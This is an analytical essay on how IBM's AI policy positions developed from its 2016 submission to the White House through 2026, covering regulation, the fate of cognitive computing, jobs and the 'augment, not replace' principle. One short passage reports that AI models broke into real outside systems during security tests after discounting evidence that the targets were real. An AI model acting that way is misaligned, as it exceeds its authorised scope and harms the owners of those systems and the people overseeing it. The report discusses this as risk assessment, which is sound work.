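Some of the ideas in the responses came from the White House. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said in a speech on 7 July that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. SIIA repeated the point to OSTP two weeks later, and the October report quotes Furman's speech. SIIA also quoted a 2014 White House report that had urged agencies to expand their technical expertise, the subject of Recommendation 5 in the October report. These similarities between SIIA's comment and the October report therefore don't by themselves show that SIIA influenced the report.

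Better evidence would be an unusual request that the council adopted, a distinctive phrase or a citation. The council mentioned IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Watson's quiz victory and a remark by IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, that the company was betting itself on AI, but none of this came from the essay. The phrase "cognitive computing" occurs only in a footnote to Rometty's remark and in the list of references. The footnote quotes a *Fortune* article that explains the phrase as IBM's term for applied AI and machine learning, although IBM wanted policymakers to see it differently.

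The passage on human-machine teams is probably the strongest sign of IBM's influence on the report. In it, the council wrote of "intelligence augmentation" and cited a study of lymph node images in which AI alone had an error rate of 7.5 per cent in detecting cancer, a pathologist 3.5 per cent, and the two together 0.5 per cent. The report also closes by saying that AI can "augment our intelligence". But Microsoft, DeepMind and the radiologists had all written about augmentation too. The council also treated augmentation as one use of AI alongside automation, and said that a core aim of the field had been to "automate or replicate intelligent behavior", a description IBM had hoped to move the discussion away from.

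The council cited only two of the 161 responses by name, DeepMind's and Human Rights Watch's, in a footnote on autonomous weapons. DeepMind had asked the government to support an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The council recommended only that the government finish writing a single policy on such weapons, so a response could be cited without its proposal being adopted. Officials may also have found IBM's essay useful without citing it. It is impossible to tell from the published report whether they did, though drafts or correspondence might contain evidence.

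IBM welcomed the October report in a statement, claiming that the report recognized what the company had "believed all along". The statement shows that IBM was pleased with the report, or wanted to appear so, but not that IBM had shaped it. IBM could have welcomed the report even if no one at the White House had read its submission. The company also had a commercial reason to present the agreement as an endorsement. Its claim fits the report's passage on human-machine teams much better than those on wages, bias and general AI.

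## IBM's positions and forecasts after 2016

IBM's essay barely touched on regulation, but the company had given its views on the subject to the Department of Commerce seven weeks before replies to OSTP were due. The department had asked for comments on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects and machines with an internet connection. In a letter dated 2 June 2016, IBM (2016) urged governments to "wait and see" before introducing any rules specific to these devices. IBM gave the kind of reasons that the essay lacks, arguing that existing law already covered many of the problems, such as privacy, and that the technology was changing so fast that premature rules "could stifle innovation". It thought contracts, industry codes, open standards and competition could close gaps in the law, and that government should add only the minimum rules needed.

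The letter is about devices, but AI was part of the argument, since IBM cited cognitive computing as its example of rapid change. IBM also saw no need for new liability rules. Even for self-driving cars, it wanted officials to identify actual problems before they wrote any. IBM was therefore broadly arguing against regulation in 2016, though not in the AI essay, which some people remember that way. The two documents may differ partly because Commerce, unlike OSTP, asked whether existing policies were adequate.

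The letter also addresses control better than the essay does. Where nobody can oversee a self-driving car or a robot, IBM wanted the machine to resist attacks, lose functions gradually instead of failing all at once, and recover without help.

### From principles to precision regulation

In January 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, took part in a panel on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and IBM published a set of principles. The company promised that its AI would assist people. It also promised to disclose where it used AI and what data the AI was trained on, to let clients keep their own data and insights, and to help workers learn new skills. None of these promises called for government action. IT World Canada's *IBM CEO assures us that AI won't attain consciousness* also quoted a prediction from the principles that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness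 or independent agency".

In December 2017, Dario Gil, an IBM vice president, presented the principles to a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Dario Gil*, Gil (2017) repeated the comparison with car brakes but said that trust comes from training, "exhaustive testing" and experience, whereas the 2016 essay had relied on experience. Gil also opposed taxing automation, a position IBM still holds.

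IBM first set out detailed duties for companies in January 2020, in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, where it declared that it was "past time to move from principles to policy". By precision regulation IBM meant regulating particular uses of AI in proportion to their risk, and not the technology itself. A company would first assess how much harm a system could do, given its purpose, how much of the work it automates and how heavily its users rely on it. It would then have five duties, which would be stricter for riskier systems:

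- appoint a senior official responsible for AI ethics
- assess the risks, and keep detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses
- disclose the system's purpose
- explain decisions that significantly affect people
- test for bias before and after release

This was a large change from "wait and see", but IBM was more cautious about the last duty, bias testing, which it wanted companies to carry out without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". It proposed that governments instead encourage companies to follow agreed standards, for instance by reducing the legal liability of firms that obtained certification. The 2016 essay had mentioned independent certification in passing, and IBM now gave it a specific, though voluntary, role. In a poll IBM quoted in the same paper, however, two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans supported regulations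 such as risk assessments and bias testing before release.

Ryan Hagemann, one of the paper's two authors, is almost certainly the Hagemann who signed the Niskanen Center's 2016 response to OSTP, since IBM's biography says he had been the center's director of technology policy. The center's response isn't evidence of IBM's views in 2016, but the two documents show that someone who had asked OSTP for restraint could later endorse five duties for AI companies, provided the government left enough of the detail to standards bodies.

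### Federal law instead of state law

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, argued for precision regulation before another Senate subcommittee. She asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who testified beside her, proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. IBM preferred to build on existing regulators, and in a filing to OSTP that year it again opposed a single AI regulator.

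OSTP asked for advice again in 2025, this time for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In its reply of 28 February, which Montgomery signed, IBM (2025) called for a "permissive regulatory regime". This wording was probably partly tact, since IBM promised an "American Golden Age" in the same sentence, but its position had also changed. IBM now wanted impact assessments for high-risk AI to be "voluntary", whereas Montgomery had previously wanted Congress to require them, and it opposed mandatory third-party audits. Its main request on regulation was a federal law that would override the growing number of state AI laws.

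IBM still suggested that AI-specific laws could define high-risk and prohibited uses and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It conceded that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, might need new rules "at some point", but thought the danger of getting such rules wrong was too great for now. It also opposed restrictions on releasing open models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

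IBM's position on audits is unclear. Its policy page *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, parts of which date from about 2024, was still online in August 2026 and recommends "regular audits of algorithms and public reporting on their impacts". This recommendation is consistent with the 2025 filing only if companies may audit themselves.

By October 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was asking for less regulation than IBM had earlier. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he said he wanted federal legislation and was sorry that Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to suspend state AI laws had failed. But when the reporters asked what the federal government should require, he named only existing laws, such as those on mail fraud and consumer protection, which could be used against anyone who tried to "purposefully misuse AI". Fraud law is poorly suited to cases where a lender's model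 wrongly rejects people without anyone intending it, and IBM's 2020 paper had proposed bias testing for such cases.

According to the lawyers Bregman and Mendelsohn, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state AI laws and favoured a light federal approach over a separate AI regulator. IBM had asked for both, but so had much of the industry, so the overlap is no better evidence of IBM's influence than the similarities with the October 2016 report.

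### Reviewing the models themselves

Krishna took a new position in May 2026, when he accepted government reviews of AI models for national security risks, as long as each review took "a few days or a few weeks". The government had already begun to review models from companies such as Google and Microsoft. He told the interviewer in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that too much regulation would be terrible, but that with too little "we may not love the outcome". In June, Krishna (2026) applauded President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*. CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation* quotes him as wanting light guardrails that let the government step in when it has some evidence that "something may be too dangerous".

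A security review of a model examines what the model can do, whichever industry uses it, so it regulates the technology itself, an approach IBM had opposed since at least 2020. IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, nevertheless repeated the older position in September. According to Scott (2026), in *AI Agents And Record Valuations Fuel Market Rally*, Cohn wanted to regulate AI's outcomes and not AI itself, and thought that the regulators of finance, medicines and aviation were already equipped to do this. The two positions are compatible if IBM regards national security as an exception. The exception may also place little burden on IBM, because its own models are mostly small and the reviews would apply mainly to its competitors and suppliers.

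IBM's basic worry has hardly changed in ten years. The word "stifle" appears in the June 2016 letter, in Banavar's paper on trust and in the 2025 filing. It appears again in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (October 2026), where the head of IBM India praised that country's rules and called AI governance "very, very critical". But IBM has changed how much it would make compulsory, from very little in 2016 to a good deal between 2020 and 2023, and less again since 2025, apart from the security reviews.

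### What became of cognitive computing

Medicine had been the essay's main example of cognitive computing, and at Davos Rometty still described Watson as an adviser on cancer. She argued that India, which had one oncologist for every 1,600 patients, could not manage without such technology.

A University of Texas audit found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent about $62 million on a Watson-based cancer adviser that was not in clinical use. The auditors examined the contracts and spending, not the quality of the system's advice, so the project is better evidence about IBM's product than about AI in medicine. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The sale included data products from IBM's large 2016 purchase of Truven, a health-data company.

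IBM also came to use the term less. Gil's testimony in 2017 was mostly about "artificial intelligence", the phrase IBM had wanted to avoid a year earlier. In 2023 IBM named its new AI platform watsonx, keeping the Watson brand but not the theory behind it. Millward (2026) reports in *IBM CEO Krishna* that the company's business in AI platforms, agents, assistants and orchestration was worth more than $1.5 billion. Agents are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, so selling them may conflict with IBM's 2017 prediction about "independent agency", depending on what IBM meant by "independent".

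Cognitive computing was a poor forecast of where the technology was going. The field moved to general-purpose models that can draft a contract or write software without anyone building a separate system for each profession. The essay's list of research gaps has held up much better than its product pitch, since today's models do much of what IBM said machine learning still lacked. But IBM did not foresee that filling those gaps would make cognitive computing obsolete as a category.

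### Jobs at IBM and elsewhere

In 2016 IBM said that AI may displace jobs but "does not replace them". But in May 2023 Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of the company's roughly 26,000 staff who did not deal with customers, or about 7,800 jobs, over five years. Two years later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. He added that IBM's total employment had risen, because the savings paid for more programmers and salespeople.

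This is close to what IBM predicted for total employment, but less reassuring for human resources staff, unless they moved into the programming jobs. CEOInterviews reports that IBM also tripled its recruitment of recent graduates in 2026, and that Krishna's reason was that AI makes new staff productive sooner. But he told Millward that customers wanted help with, among other things, doing the same work or more with fewer people. The consultancy Bain reports $4.5 billion in productivity gains inside IBM over three years, a figure that doesn't show how much came from a smaller payroll.

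One company can grow while its industry shrinks, so the wider labour market is a better test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. The falls were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks, and did not appear where it mainly helps people do them. This supports IBM's distinction between augmenting and replacing workers, but it is also evidence that AI replaces some of them. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption to the US labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. Both results can be true, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both also predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

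Cohn argued in September 2026 that AI would be good for employment overall, citing nearly full employment and the labour needed to build data centres. The employment figure counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but the building work is weak evidence because it depends on a construction boom and has little bearing on how AI will affect office jobs. IBM's forecast about total employment has held so far, but the phrase "does not replace them" was too strong.

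### Were the risks overstated?

IBM's claim that people often overstated the risks is hard to test because the company did not name those risks. The claim may have been fair about the systems of 2016, but it looks much weaker now. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, which partly supports IBM's view, but it thought so mainly because the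 models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Those abilities are growing, so their limits are a poor basis for saying that the risks can "in any case be managed and mitigated".

### Can anyone check "augment, not replace"?

IBM has kept one idea from the essay almost intact. In its current principles, which still use the term "cognitive systems", IBM says the purpose of its AI is to "augment, not replace, human intelligence". Because this promise is about intelligence and not workers, IBM can cut most of a department and still claim to have kept it, as long as the people who remain make the decisions.

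IBM's *Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a paper from the company's AI ethics board, is the most serious attempt to make the idea measurable. It describes a European bank that used AI to reduce the number of false fraud alerts its clerks had to review. The clerks had less tedious work but did not catch more fraud, so IBM concluded that the system had not augmented their intelligence. Part of IBM's remedy was to let the AI decide some alerts alone, because the clerks had very little chance of spotting the 0.1 per cent that mattered. This may well have been the right decision for the bank, but it improved the result by removing people from part of the work.

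At another bank, analysts at first carefully checked an AI system's assessments of possible money laundering, but after a few months they were following its recommendations blindly. An inspector who asked only whether a person had approved each decision would have found nothing wrong.

The ethics board also recognized that helping one employee can make a colleague's tasks obsolete, but none of its proposed measures counts lost jobs. The measures include productivity, errors, customer satisfaction and cost savings. Cost savings include savings on labour, so a company that used AI to dismiss half its staff could score well. IBM set no thresholds for the measures and named nobody to check them. Its shorter guide, *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, repeats the principle as its first recommendation but adds no target. The guide also carries a promotion for software that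 will "automate repetitive tasks".

For IBM as a whole, "augment, not replace" is therefore a statement of purpose. It could become a commitment for a particular product if IBM or its customer compared how well people did the work with and without the system, recorded what happened to everyone whose tasks it took over, and let an outsider see the results. Of these three steps, the first bank did roughly the comparison.
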